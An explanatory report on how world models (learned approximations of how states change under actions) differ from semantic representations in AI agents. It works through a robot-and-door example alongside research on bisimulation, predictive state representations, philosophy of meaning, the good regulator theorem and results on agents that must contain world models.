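# World models and semantic representations in AI agents

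## State, meaning, action and change: the basic ideas

An AI agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions that affect them. Warehouse robots and programs that book flights through a web browser are both agents. An agent can have two kinds of knowledge about its situation. A semantic representation encodes what the situation is or signifies, such as that a door is closed or a payment has failed. A world model encodes how the situation would change if the agent acted, for example that pushing the door would probably open it. An agent can know a lot about what its situation is or signifies but very little about how its actions would change it.

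The idea of a world model comes from psychology and is older than AI. Engineers have relied on something like it since the 1950s, and it has been one of the most active topics in machine learning since about 2018. As the idea became popular, people began to use the term more broadly, and it now covers video generators, physics simulators, robot controllers and patterns of activity inside language models. Distinguishing these uses takes a few terms, most of them from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns to act from numerical rewards.

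### A robot at a door

Suppose a robot faces a door that can be in one of three states: closed and unlocked (U), closed and locked (L), or open (O). A state is everything about the environment at one moment that affects what can happen next. The colour of the paint doesn't affect whether the door opens, so it isn't part of the state. *Physical AI* (2026) similarly notes that a representation good enough to predict whether a drawer opens can omit the texture of the wood but must include the possibility of a latch.

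The robot has two actions. It can push, or it can turn the key.

| State now | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| U | push | O with probability 0.9, otherwise U |
| L | push | L |
| U | turn the key | L |
| L | turn the key | U |
| O | either | O |

This table is the door's transition function. It gives the probability P(s' | s, a) of each next state s', given the current state s and an action a. For example, P(O | U, push) is 0.9 and P(O | L, push) is 0.

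An observation is the information about the state that the agent receives. The robot's camera distinguishes only "closed" from "open", so U and L produce the same observation. If half of all closed doors are locked, a push on a door that looks closed will open it with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. This figure is an average over unlocked doors, which open nine times in ten, and locked doors, which never open, because the robot cannot tell them apart.

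Past observations can help an agent infer what the present one does not show. Suppose the robot pushes the door and it stays shut. The probability that the door is locked and the push fails is 0.5 (half the doors are locked, and every push on them fails). The probability that it is unlocked and the push fails is 0.05 (half the doors are unlocked, and one push in ten on them fails). The chance that the door is locked has therefore risen from 1/2 to 0.5/0.55, or 10/11, even though the camera image has not changed. Researchers call this kind of setting a partially observable Markov decision process. "Markov" means that the present state and the action fix the probabilities of what comes next, whatever happened earlier. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) builds the whole subject from this framework.

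A policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed, and its goal if it has one, to an action. For example, a policy for opening a door could be to push and, if the door stays closed, turn the key and push again. This opens nine closed doors in ten, because each door gets exactly one push while unlocked, either before or after the key is turned. The rule contains no probabilities or next states. Many successful agents are model-free, meaning that they learn to act without a separate component for predicting next states.

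### Prediction and judgement

A semantic representation of the same scene might contain the category "door", the condition "closed", a sentence such as "a closed office door with a keyhole below the handle", and a measure of how closely the image resembles other images of doors. If someone has told the robot that the door is locked, the representation can contain that too. The 0.9 and the fact that the key swaps U and L belong to the world model, and the semantic representation can omit them. The world model doesn't need the word "door", since its table would make the same predictions if the states were renamed 1, 2 and 3.

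An agent can know the current state and predict the result of each action without knowing which action to choose. Suppose a robot knows that a door is locked and can either push it or turn the key. Its world model predicts that the door will still be locked after a push and unlocked after a turn of the key. If the goal is an open door, neither first move achieves it, and a score that only checks whether the door is open gives both moves zero.

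The robot lacks a value function, which scores each state by how good it is for the robot's goal, counting what can follow from it. With one action left, an open door has a value of 1, an unlocked door 0.9 (the chance that the last push works) and a locked door 0. Turning the key is then clearly the best action. If the goal were instead to leave the building secure for the night, every prediction would stay the same, but the robot should leave the key alone. The robot needs a value function to rank the states it predicts, and without predictions it could score only its current state.

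### From Craik to learned models

Kenneth Craik, a Scottish psychologist, put the idea forward in 1943 in *The Nature of Explanation*. He suggested that an organism might carry in its head a "small-scale model" of external reality "and of its own possible actions", and so try out alternatives before committing itself to one. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* quotes the sentence but leaves out the actions, which matter most here. Craik also made clear that a model need not look like its object. Kelvin's tide predictor, a set of pulleys on levers, looked nothing like the sea, but it gave the right water levels because its parts combined in the same way as the components of a tide.

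Early AI programs used hand-written models of toy environments, which did not scale to realistic ones. By the late 1980s the roboticist Rodney Brooks had rejected explicit models, arguing that the world is its own best model. Another approach was to learn the model instead of writing it by hand. In Dyna, a family of systems that Richard Sutton introduced in 1990, the agent builds a world model from experience and then uses it to practise. As in the door example, the agent has a policy, a value function (Sutton's "evaluation function") and a world model that imitates the real environment one step at a time. The value of a state should equal the highest total of immediate reward and next-state value that any single action can give, which is how the unlocked door got its value of 0.9.

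In *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*, Sutton tested the scheme on a six-by-nine maze. Without practice on the model, each trip to the goal added about one step to the route the system had learned. With 100 simulated steps for every real one, the system was generally following the shortest path by its fourth trip. The result is limited because the maze was small enough to store in tables and the system always received its current square as input.

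Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, worked from the images of video games. An encoder network turns each frame into a latent state, in this case a vector of 32 numbers. A second network predicts a probability distribution over the next latent state from the current one, the action and a running memory of what came before. These two networks make up the world model. They learned from 10,000 episodes of random driving, without receiving the reward. Only the third part, a controller with 867 parameters, used the reward.

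In a car-racing game that counts as solved at an average score of 900, the full system scored 906, and a version whose controller saw only the latent state of the current frame scored 632. Prediction may not explain the whole gap, because the second network's memory also gave the controller information about earlier frames. The controller also did not plan. It reacted to its inputs, which included the predictive network's internal activity. A second experiment is closer to Craik's idea. Ha and Schmidhuber trained a controller for a shooting game entirely on rollouts, which are sequences of predicted states produced by applying the world model repeatedly, and the controller then worked in the real game. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits their paper as the first to make this kind of training work at scale from images. In the later Dreamer systems, one jointly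 trained network replaces the first two.

In the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed an architecture for machine intelligence centred on a world model. The world model estimates what perception has missed about the present state, as the robot had to after its failed push, and predicts the states that would follow from a proposed sequence of actions. A separate "cost" module then scores those states using fixed drives and a trained estimate of future cost, so prediction is kept separate from judgement, as in the door example.

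### What "world model" now means

The disagreements over the term are substantive, and the deepest is whether a world model has to represent change at all. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, say that it does. For them a world model is any approximation of the transition function whose error stays within a stated bound: for every state, action and next state, the estimated probability differs from the true one by at most some number ε. A robot that puts the chance of opening an unlocked door at 0.85, and has everything else right, holds a world model of the door with ε = 0.05. They expressly set this apart from representations of the environment's state alone. (They also prove that, under certain conditions, an agent competent at enough multi-step goals must have learned such a model, whether or not anyone built one in.)

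Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, use different criteria. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose network tracks its position on a floor plan. The network has learned a world model if a simple function can read that position out of its internal activity, and the position was not already as easy to read from the camera input. The network need not represent what any action would do, because Li and colleagues want a minimal set of criteria and leave the effects of actions to future work. They look for the model inside the network rather than infer it from accurate output, because many of the disputes in this area are about how a system works. A program could predict every board in a game of tic-tac-toe from a lookup table of move sequences, and they think it unhelpful to call that a model of the game. Richens and colleagues,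 by contrast, require only accurate probabilities. Li and colleagues note that, under their own definition, the networks of Ha and Schmidhuber do not necessarily contain a world model. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) also defines the term without transitions, as a set of states and a mapping from inputs to states.

Both are reasonable to study, but they are not equally useful to the robot. A network satisfies the state-only definition if one can read "locked" from it without error, but it may still not represent what the key does.

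People who build video generators use "world model" in another sense. The company World Labs, which makes generators of 3D environments, sorts the field by output in *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (2026): renderers produce observations, simulators produce states and planners produce actions. A renderer can make a flawless aerial shot of a city whose buildings fall apart once someone tries to drive between them. In *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory objects that this taxonomy classifies a system's outputs but does not define the model inside it. The team defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world's states change, built with limited computing power.

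*WorldFoundry* (Tian, Hou and colleagues, 2026) offers a stricter test for generators. The system must keep a persistent state, interventions must alter that state in a way that constrains later predictions, and new observations must revise it. An intervention is an action treated as setting or changing part of the environment, rather than an event that is only observed. In the door example, after a failed push and a turn of the key, a model that tracks the state predicts that the next push will open the door with probability 10/11 × 0.9, about 0.82, while a model that uses only the current picture still predicts 0.45. Both could produce a convincing video of a robot pushing a door, so a convincing video doesn't show that a model tracks the state.

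In principle, a world model only needs to predict one step ahead, because a correct one-step model, applied repeatedly, gives the probabilities of the outcomes of any sequence of actions. But learned models are never quite correct, and their errors can build up over many steps. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes a "predictor", which is accurate over a single step, from a "simulator", whose rollouts stay usable over many steps, change sensibly when the actions change, and follow the laws of the domain. Its highest grade, the "evolver", is a system that revises its own model when the model's predictions fail.

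Sources differ on whether reward belongs in the world model. *OpenWorldLib* (2026) includes a reward model, along with models of transitions and observations. Chu and colleagues keep reward and policy outside, as components that use the world model's predictions. The example of the night watch at the door supports keeping them outside, because the goal changed completely while the transition table stayed the same.

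From here on, "world model" means an approximation of the transition function that an agent has learned or been given, following Richens and colleagues. A representation of the present state, however accurate, is not a world model by itself, nor is a policy or a value function. A video generator counts to the extent that it predicts what different actions would do to a state that persists from frame to frame. "Semantic representation" means any encoding of what a state or observation is or signifies, whether as a category, a description in words or a similarity to other states. Much of the research uses "world model" more loosely, and this report notes where the difference affects a result.

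## How meaning and change come apart, and when they coincide

The meaning of a state can be a true description of it, such as "a closed office door", or its similarity to other states, such as how closely one picture of a door resembles another. It can also be the state's importance for a goal, which a value function expresses as a number. These three can vary independently, and neither a description nor a similarity determines how an action will change the state.

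An unlocked door (U) and a locked one (L) share the description "closed" and the same camera image, but they respond differently to a push. A red door and a blue door differ in description and appearance but respond the same way to a push and a key. Suppose the robot is delivering medicine in a hospital and faces two unlocked doors of the same make, one leading to a broom cupboard and the other to the patient. Both doors respond identically to everything the robot can do to a door, so they differ only in meaning.

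| Two states | Description | Appearance | Importance | Response to push and key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlocked door, locked door | same ("closed") | same | different | different |
| Red unlocked door, blue unlocked door | different | different | same | same |
| Unlocked cupboard door, patient's unlocked door | different | same | different | same |

A model that merges U and L because they share a label predicts that a push opens the door with probability 0.45, which is the average for the two doors but wrong for each. It also predicts that turning the key changes nothing, since a closed door stays closed, and it treats each push as independent. It therefore gives three pushes a probability of 1 − 0.55³, or 0.83, of opening the door, and gives a push, a turn of the key and another push a probability of 1 − 0.55², or 0.70. The true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.90, respectively. The model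 ranks the worse plan higher, even though its prediction for a single push is right on average.

Likeness needs care because it can be measured in many ways. Whitney, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics-Aware Embeddings*, give the example of a dot that moves along a line. Two pictures of the dot one unit apart differ as much, pixel by pixel, as two pictures 100 units apart, whereas positions with nearby coordinates also have similar values. Their method trains an encoder to place states close together when the same actions lead to similar results. In a simulated robot-arm task, neighbouring states under this encoder had more similar values than neighbours in the raw images or in the arm's joint measurements. Whitney and colleagues add that this is not guaranteed, because states with similar but not identical successors can in general differ in value by any amount.

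### When two states count as the same

Bisimulation gives an exact criterion for two states behaving alike. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, take the definition from earlier work by Givan, Dean and Greig. It sorts the states into classes so that two states s and s' share a class exactly when, for every action a,

- the reward is the same, r(s, a) = r(s', a), and
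- the chance of landing in each class C is the same, P(C | s, a) = P(C | s', a).

A simple procedure finds the coarsest such sorting, even though the definition sounds circular because the classes appear in their own condition. The procedure starts with all the states in one class and separates those with different rewards. It then splits any class whose states differ in their chances of reaching some class, and repeats this step until nothing changes.

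Suppose a door can be open, closed but unlocked, or locked, and can be red or blue, which makes six states. The reward is 1 for every step that begins with the door open and 0 otherwise, so it separates the two open states from the four closed ones. Pushing then separates the unlocked states from the locked ones, because a push opens an unlocked door with probability 0.9 and a locked door with probability 0. Color affects neither the reward nor any transition, so there are no further splits and the six states reduce to three.

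Without the reward, U, L and O merge into a single class. If every state gives a reward of 0, the states are never split, because every action leads from the single class back into it with probability 1. Ferns and colleagues make the same point with a four-state example. Bisimulation in this form therefore doesn't describe change alone, since the reward determines which differences count. For a robot whose reward depended only on its battery, U, L and O would all be the same state.

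*AI in a vat* (Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri, 2025) uses a version that needs no reward. Two states are equivalent only if they give the same probability of each outcome the agent can receive and of reaching each class. If the outcome is a camera report of "open" or "closed" after each action, U, L and O are distinct again, and states that differ only in colour stay merged. If the camera also reports colour, all six states are distinct, even though paint doesn't affect how any door moves.

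Exact equivalence is too strict for probabilities that someone has measured or learned. A door that opens 89 times in 100 is not bisimilar to one that opens 90 times in 100. Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no relation with a distance:

d(s, s') = max over actions a of [ c_R · |r(s, a) − r(s', a)| + c_T · W(P(· | s, a), P(· | s', a)) ]

Here c_R and c_T are weights that add up to at most 1. Turning one distribution of next states into the other means moving probability between states, and W is the smallest possible total of the amount moved times the distance it moves. With weights of 0.1 and 0.9 and the reward for open doors, the two nearly identical unlocked doors are about 0.01 apart, while U and L are 0.89 apart, out of a maximum possible distance of 1.

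This distance depends on the action for which two states differ most, even if no sensible agent would take it. *Task-Aware Exploration via a Predictive Bisimulation Metric* (2026) describes a variant, introduced by Castro, that compares states only under a fixed policy. If the robot pushes unlocked doors and turns the key in locked ones, the distance between U and L falls from 0.89 to 0.089, because the robot gets through either door and the locked one only needs an extra step. The paper describes such distances as capturing the "abstract semantics of both rewards and transition dynamics". In this usage, a state's meaning already includes importance and change.

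The collapse under equal rewards is also a problem for trained systems when rewards are rare. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports one remedy, by Kemertas and Aumentado-Armstrong. They give the agent extra rewards that it generates itself and train it to infer which action led from one state to the next, so that the encoder can distinguish states using signals other than the task's reward.

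### States made of predictions

Bisimulation compares states that are already listed. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) instead builds the state from predictions about tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "turn the key, see a closed door, push, see an open door". Its prediction is the probability of those observations if the agent takes those actions. A predictive state representation is a set of these probabilities that is sufficient to determine the prediction for every other test.

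At a closed door, the test just given and the simpler test "push, see an open door" are enough. With the simpler test listed first, the predictions are (0.9, 0) for an unlocked door and (0, 0.9) for a locked one. A robot that has just arrived holds (0.45, 0.45), and one failed push changes this to (0.08, 0.82). These two predictions make up the robot's whole state and replace a belief about the lock, but they concern only actions and camera reports.

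Littman and colleagues use an environment of five positions in a row. The action "float" moves the agent one place left or right at random, and "reset" sends it to the right-hand end. The agent observes a 1 only if it resets when it is already there. Straight after a reset, another reset is certain to give a 1. After one or two floats the chance is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it keeps falling towards 0.2. Remembering a fixed number of past steps is not enough to predict this chance exactly, because the last reset may lie further back. The agent can instead keep two predictions, the chance of a 1 if it resets now and the chance if it resets after one more float.

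Updating that pair takes a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues prove that a linear rule never needs more tests than there are hidden states in the smallest partially observable Markov decision process for the environment. *Predictive State Representations* (Singh, James and Rudary, 2012) shows that predictive states are strictly more general than finite sets of hidden states. Three predictions can completely describe some systems that no finite set of hidden states can reproduce. This is possible because the coefficients in the update rule, unlike probabilities, can be negative.

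Predictions alone don't determine what matters for a goal. Littman and colleagues leave out reward because they want to predict the environment, not control it. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) shows that states built only from predicted observations can represent rewards inaccurately. For example, if the hospital camera reports only "open" or "closed", the doors to the cupboard and the patient's room pass the same tests with the same probabilities.

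The successor representation also describes a state by its future, but by the future under one way of behaving. Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, introduced it on the principle that an agent should generalise between two states to the extent that their successors are similar. For a policy π, the entry M(s, x) is the expected number of future visits to state x after starting from s, with each later visit discounted:

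M(s, x) = E[ Σ γᵗ · 1(state at time t + 1 is x) ]

With a discount factor γ of 0.9, an open door that stays open counts as 10 visits. For the same locked door, with the same transition table, the entry for "open" is 0 if the robot's policy is always to push, and 8.9 if its policy is to turn the key in locked doors and push unlocked ones.

Carvalho, Tomov and colleagues (2024) describe this as caching in *Predictive representations*. A predictive model can answer almost any question about the future, given enough computation, while a predictive representation stores the answers to a few questions in advance. The value of state s is the sum over all states x of M(s, x) times the reward in x, so when the goal changes, only the rewards need updating, but when a lock changes, the stored predictions of visits become wrong. The basic successor representation also averages over the actions that the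 policy takes, so it cannot show what an untaken action would do and is therefore not a world model in the sense used here.

Carvalho and colleagues review an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues that uses this difference. People learned two chains of states, one ending in $10 and the other in $1. The experimenters then swapped either the payments or the links to the final states, and retrained people on only the later part of each chain. Either swap made the other starting point the better choice. A learner with a full model should adapt to both swaps, but one with only a successor representation should adapt only to the swapped payments. People adapted to both but did significantly better with the swapped payments. Momennejad and colleagues concluded that people combine the two methods. Carvalho and colleagues also describe an explanation that doesn't involve mental simulation, in which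 learning about a later state automatically revises stored predictions for earlier states linked with it.

### If meaning is what would follow

Predictive states strengthen an old objection to distinguishing semantic representations from world models. If a list of predictions can serve as the state, then perhaps a state's meaning is just what would follow from it.

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), the philosopher Charles Peirce begins with the logicians' definition of a clear idea as one that a person will recognise wherever it turns up and will not confuse with any other. A perfect classifier of doors would meet that standard, but Peirce thought it too low. His pragmatic maxim is to consider what conceivable practical effects we take a thing to have, and then "our conception of these effects is the whole of our conception of the object". In his example, calling something hard means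 that many other substances will not scratch it. By the same rule, calling a door locked means that a push will not open it and that the right key will release it.

*Pragmatism and Existence* (1948) takes Peirce's maxim to mean that the idea of an object is the idea of what it will do, and what will happen to it, under various conditions. This is close to a description of a transition function. In his first version, Peirce allowed that if a diamond burned up before anything had pressed on it, whether it had been hard was a question about how we choose to speak. By 1905 he held instead that its hardness was a real fact about what would have happened. The amended maxim also covers pushes that nobody makes, as the door's table does.

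Wilfrid Sellars reached a similar position starting from logic. In *Concepts as Involving Laws and Inconceivable without Them* (1948), he held that a concept's identity depends on the inferences it licenses, including those that rest on laws of nature and not on logic alone. In *Counterfactuals, Dispositions, and the Causal Modalities* (1958), he argued that a word describes a thing, rather than just labelling it, only because applying the word has further implications. On this view, a robot that prints "locked" but makes no particular prediction about what a push will do has labelled the door without describing it.

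I take the objection to be right about one thing.

An agent that expected nothing of locked doors would not fully understand what "locked" means. But a network can still output the word correctly without correctly predicting what happens when someone pushes a locked door. *Semiosis and the Proof of Pragmaticism* (2023) explains that Peirce treats knowledge of effects as the third grade of clearness, after familiarity and definition, so an agent can reach the lower grades and stop there. For Peirce, the difference between the two abilities is between a partial and a full grasp of a concept, and for Sellars it is between labelling and describing.

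The implications of a word also differ from the transition function. From "locked" a person can infer that somebody wanted to keep others out and that a key probably exists. From "patient's room" a person can infer that one should knock. These inferences are about the past and about what is proper, and no table of next states contains them. It is also unclear which predictions belong to a word's meaning. If all of them do, a robot that lowers its estimate for unlocked doors from 0.9 to 0.85 has changed what it means by "unlocked", though it seems only to have learned something about doors. If only some do, part of the world model lies outside meaning.

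### Meaning as reference or function

Other accounts ground meaning in perception rather than in consequences. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Stevan Harnad asked how symbols inside a machine could mean anything to the machine itself. He compared the problem to learning Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, in which every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. He answered that some symbols must name categories that the system can pick out through its senses, by detecting features that the members share. Combinations of these symbols can then give meaning to others, so a system with "horse" and "stripes" can acquire "zebra".

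On Harnad's account, meaning and prediction stay almost entirely separate for "door", "red" and "closed", since a system can pick these out from images without predicting anything. But U and L look the same in an image, so to learn what "locked" refers to, the robot has to push the door or try the key to tell them apart. It could instead define "locked" by combining concepts, as "closed, and does not open when pushed", but this definition includes a prediction about an action. For properties that observation does not reveal, grounding a word and learning what actions do can be the same task.

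In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) and *Biosemantics* (1989), Ruth Millikan argues that a signal represents the condition that must hold for the systems that use it to do their job in the way that explains their past success. A beaver's tail slap on the water represents danger, even if beavers have no theory of predators, because diving for cover in response has helped other beavers only when there was danger.

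Suppose a signal in the robot triggers the key-turning routine, and designers or training kept this arrangement because it works when doors are locked. On Millikan's view, the signal then means "locked", even if the robot contains no prediction of what the key will do. Facts about change still explain the signal's meaning, but they are facts about doors and the robot's history, which the robot need not represent. Of the views considered here, Millikan's leaves the most room for an agent that represents its situation without having a world model.

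### The smallest model of an agent's experience

If a state's meaning consisted entirely of what would follow for the agent, a model that reproduced all of the agent's possible experience would capture all of that meaning. Rosas and colleagues study how small such a model can be. Their motivating case is a tester who wants to try out an AI agent before releasing it, using a simulation that takes little compute but that the agent could never distinguish from the real environment. Their title alludes to the brain in a vat, a philosophical thought experiment in which a brain receives all its signals from a computer.

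They call the agent's possible experience an interface, meaning the probability of every sequence of outcomes given every sequence of actions. They use "world model" more broadly than this report does, for any process with internal states that generates the interface, whether those states track the surroundings or only someone's beliefs about them. Such a model always exists, because a machine that remembers its whole history can generate the interface, but its memory grows without end.

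Merging bisimilar states makes a model smaller without changing the interface, but it doesn't always produce the smallest model. For example, the door model could have a fourth state, "closed, lock unknown", that behaves exactly like an even mixture of U and L. This state is bisimilar to neither, so merging doesn't remove it. But it is redundant, because a three-state simulation that starts in U half the time and in L half the time gives the same experience.

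One can check for this kind of redundancy by listing, for each state, the probability of every outcome sequence under every action sequence, then counting how many of these lists are linearly independent. If the count equals the number of states, no ordinary model with fewer states can generate the interface. The count for the door is three, so an ordinary model needs at least three states, as in the model with U, L and O.

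Some interfaces have no ordinary model that gets down to this count. Rosas and colleagues show that a more general kind of model always can, if its internal weights are allowed to be quasi-probabilities, which add up to 1 but may be negative. The weights on three internal states might be 0.7, 0.5 and −0.2. Such a model still gives correct, ordinary probabilities for everything the agent can observe. But a tester cannot simulate its internal history by drawing one state after another, because nothing happens with probability −0.2. The predictions are right, and there is no readable account of what is going on behind them. Rosas and colleagues present this as a basic trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. (The negative coefficients in predictive state representations have the same source.)

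A tester who wants to know what the agent could learn can instead group histories, putting two in the same state when they lead to the same predictions for every possible future. The result is the ε-transducer, which Rosas and colleagues prove is the unique smallest model whose states contain only information from the past. Two ideal predictors with the same interface may start with quite different models of the world, but both arrive at the ε-transducer once each merges its own beliefs that make the same predictions.

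Even the smallest model can need infinitely many states. Three states are enough to simulate the door, but an agent that has to infer from experience whether the door is locked must track the odds. Each failed push multiplies the odds that it is locked by ten, and each turn of the key inverts them, so they can be 10ᵏ to 1 for any integer k. To track them exactly, the agent needs a separate state for each value.

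Testers may also want to trace a bad outcome back to its cause, but not every model can run in reverse. Suppose the robot starts at a closed door and the door is now open after a push. If that was the only push, the door must have been closed and unlocked a moment earlier. If it was the tenth, the door was almost certainly open already. Rosas and colleagues prove that a model is reversible only if the present state and the latest action determine the previous state, and here they do not. When a model fails this condition, a tester can still infer the likely starting state from the full record of actions and outcomes.

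These results all apply to models that reproduce the interface perfectly. Merging states that are only nearly alike, as a bisimulation distance allows, makes the reproduction inexact. Even a perfect model keeps only the differences that can show up in the agent's outcomes. If the agent's camera reports only "open" or "closed" and the agent cannot enter a room, the smallest model merges the cupboard with the patient's room. If the outcomes include a reward for delivering the medicine, the model keeps the two apart, but only as states with different futures. The interface doesn't determine which state to call "patient", so the tester has to supply that label.

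## Deciding whether an agent needs a model of change

Even for a single door, an exact model of what a robot can learn from experience needs infinitely many states, and learning an approximate one still takes data and computing time. An engineer who can get the same behaviour without a model has good reason to leave it out. Rodney Brooks built robots on this principle. In the standard design, one part of a robot turns sensor readings into an internal description of the surroundings, and other parts reason about that description. *Intelligence Without Representation* (Brooks, 1991) instead divides the robot into activities that run in parallel, each linking perception directly to action. Brooks's mobile robots worked without supervision in ordinary offices. He called the world its own best model because the robots could sense it whenever they needed information about it.

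Brooks rejected AI's traditional schemes of representation, along with explicit representations of goals, but he said a robot could still hold "partial models of the world". He explained this in a later reply, quoted in Jordanous (2020), *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, though readers often took him to have rejected representation altogether. His rejection of explicit goals matters most here, because a robot with a single built-in purpose never has to work out what a new goal requires and can follow a fixed rule such as "push, turn the key, push again".

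Choosing that rule still required some knowledge of change. Suppose a push opens an unlocked door with probability q, and half of all closed doors are locked. The rule opens a door with probability q, while three pushes without the key open it with probability 0.5 × (1 − (1 − q)³), so the rule is better whenever q is above about 0.38. A designer or a training process had to get this comparison right, but for this goal the finished robot doesn't need to distinguish a q of 0.9 from a q of 0.6. Whether it needs the probability itself depends on how many other goals it has.

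### The good regulator theorem

An older argument seems to show that every successful controller needs a model, whatever its goals. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, considered a regulator whose actions, together with the state of some system, determine an outcome. They counted regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z), is as low as possible. Low entropy means the outcomes are predictable, and entropy is zero when the same outcome occurs every time.

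In their proof, Conant and Ashby suppose that in one system state an optimal regulator sometimes takes an action leading to one outcome and sometimes an action leading to another. Shifting some probability towards whichever outcome is already more common would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Every action an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it could drop all but one of them without doing any worse. The resulting regulator is a function from system states to actions, and they call it a model of the system. They concede that other regulators can be just as successful without being models, but describe these as "unnecessarily complex".

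A function from states to actions is a policy, and it can be trivial. For example, a robot's policy might be to turn the key at every closed door. Its camera reading is "closed" each time, so the entropy of the readings is zero. By Conant and Ashby's definition, this robot models the door, although it could treat a door painted on a brick wall the same way.

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, Wentworth (2021) adds that the regulator in the proof receives the exact state of the system as its input, so a regulator that copies its input to its output also counts as a model. He reworks the argument for a regulator that has only partial information and tries to maximise expected utility. The simplest optimal regulator then behaves as if it calculated the probability of each possible system state and then chose its action from those probabilities alone, though it need not carry out that calculation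 internally.

Wentworth then gives four conditions under which a regulator must store something that can fairly be called a model. It must act optimally. It must receive some information early and some later, so that it has to remember the early information. It must store no more than it needs. Finally, the later information must determine which of many tasks it faces, and these must be varied enough that any two different beliefs about the system call for different behaviour in at least one task. Under these conditions, the regulator's memory must be equivalent to the probabilities of the system's possible states, given the early information.

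Suppose the robot learns its task only after it reaches the door. If the task is to open the door within two actions, a robot that has just arrived should push twice, because that works with probability 0.495, compared with 0.45 for turning the key and then pushing. If it has already seen one push fail, it should turn the key and then push, which works with probability 0.82. The robot must therefore remember whether a push has failed. This memory is a belief about the present state. It includes predictions of what pushing or turning the key would do only if the robot is also uncertain about how the door responds.

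Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*, note that artificial life researchers have built many systems that perform tasks but apparently contain no model. They preserve the older intuition that a good regulator needs a model by bringing in an observer, who can interpret any agent that succeeds at a regulation task as having one. This is compatible with Brooks's position, because an interpretation that an observer can always supply doesn't show what the robot has learned.

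### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues replace the single task with a large family of goals and ask what an agent must have learned if it does well at all of them. They assume an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. They also assume that the agent observes the full state and that it can reach every state from every other by some sequence of actions.

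The door example violates two of these assumptions because the camera doesn't show the lock and no action closes an open door. Both assumptions would hold if a lamp beside the door lit up whenever the door was locked and the robot had a third action, pulling, which shuts an open door and leaves it unlocked.

A simple goal in this framework names a set of states or actions and a time: now, at the next step, or eventually. An agent can also receive a sequence of simple goals to meet in order, and the sequence's depth is the number of goals in it. "Turn the key now, then eventually have the door open, then have it closed at the next step" has depth three. When goals are joined by "or", the depth is that of the longest alternative. Richens and colleagues write these goals in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, and cite recent agents trained to follow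 instructions in it.

The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and picks one action. For each goal up to depth n, an agent with failure rate δ must succeed with a probability of at least (1 − δ) times the highest probability any agent could achieve. If the best chance of meeting some goal is 0.9, an agent with δ = 0.1 must meet it with a probability of at least 0.81. The definition places no conditions on how the agent works or was trained.

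Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof is a procedure for finding the estimate. Anyone who can give the agent goals and watch its first actions can follow this procedure without looking inside the agent.

### Reading a probability from choices

The procedure works by offering the robot bets. To find the probability that a push opens an unlocked door, the experimenter gives the robot a goal that depends on the results of 25 pushes, each made when the door is closed and unlocked. The robot's first action commits it to one side of the bet. If it starts by pushing, the door must then open in at most k of the 25 trials, and if it starts by turning the key, the door must open in more than k. Neither action puts the robot at a disadvantage, because it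 can always get back to an unlocked door.

If the true probability is 0.9, the chance of more than 22 openings is 0.54 and the chance of more than 23 is 0.27. A perfect robot therefore bets on "more than k" for every k up to 22 and on "at most k" from 23 onwards. It switches at 23, the median number of openings, and the procedure converts this into an estimate of the probability, (23 − 0.5)/25 = 0.90. Each choice reveals one inequality about the door, as the fixed rule of push, key and push did, and a series of goals with different thresholds narrows down the probability.

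A less competent robot, with δ = 0.5, may take the worse side of a bet if that side is at least half as likely as the other. Here it can choose either side only at k = 22, so the estimate is either 0.90 or 0.86.

Each trial uses two simple goals, one for making the push and one for its result. The opening move adds one more, so 25 trials make a goal of depth 51. At this depth, the general bound for a transition with P = 0.5 is √(0.5/50) = 0.10 for a perfect agent and about 0.14 for an agent with δ = 0.5. For P = 0.9, the bounds are 0.06 and 0.085.

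An agent that often fails can still reveal probabilities accurately if its goals are deep enough. An agent that achieves only 1% of the best possible success rate on goals of depth 5,001 reveals a probability of 0.5 as accurately as a perfect agent does at depth 51. At depth 51, even a perfect agent may not have learned that a rare event can happen, because its choices determine a probability of 0.01 only to within 0.02. Transitions that are certain or impossible can be recovered exactly, because an agent with δ below 1 cannot rely on something that never happens.

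One can object that these goals are indirect questions about probability. Few people would ask a robot to open a door more than 22 times in 25, and an agent that handles such requests well has more or less been asked for the probability of success. The proof needs only about n goals for each probability, far fewer than the definition of the agent suggests, but they have to be goals of this kind, where the better choice changes at a known threshold. An agent that performs well on thousands of errands with obvious best plans might never face a close choice, and its behavior would then only loosely constrain the probabilities.

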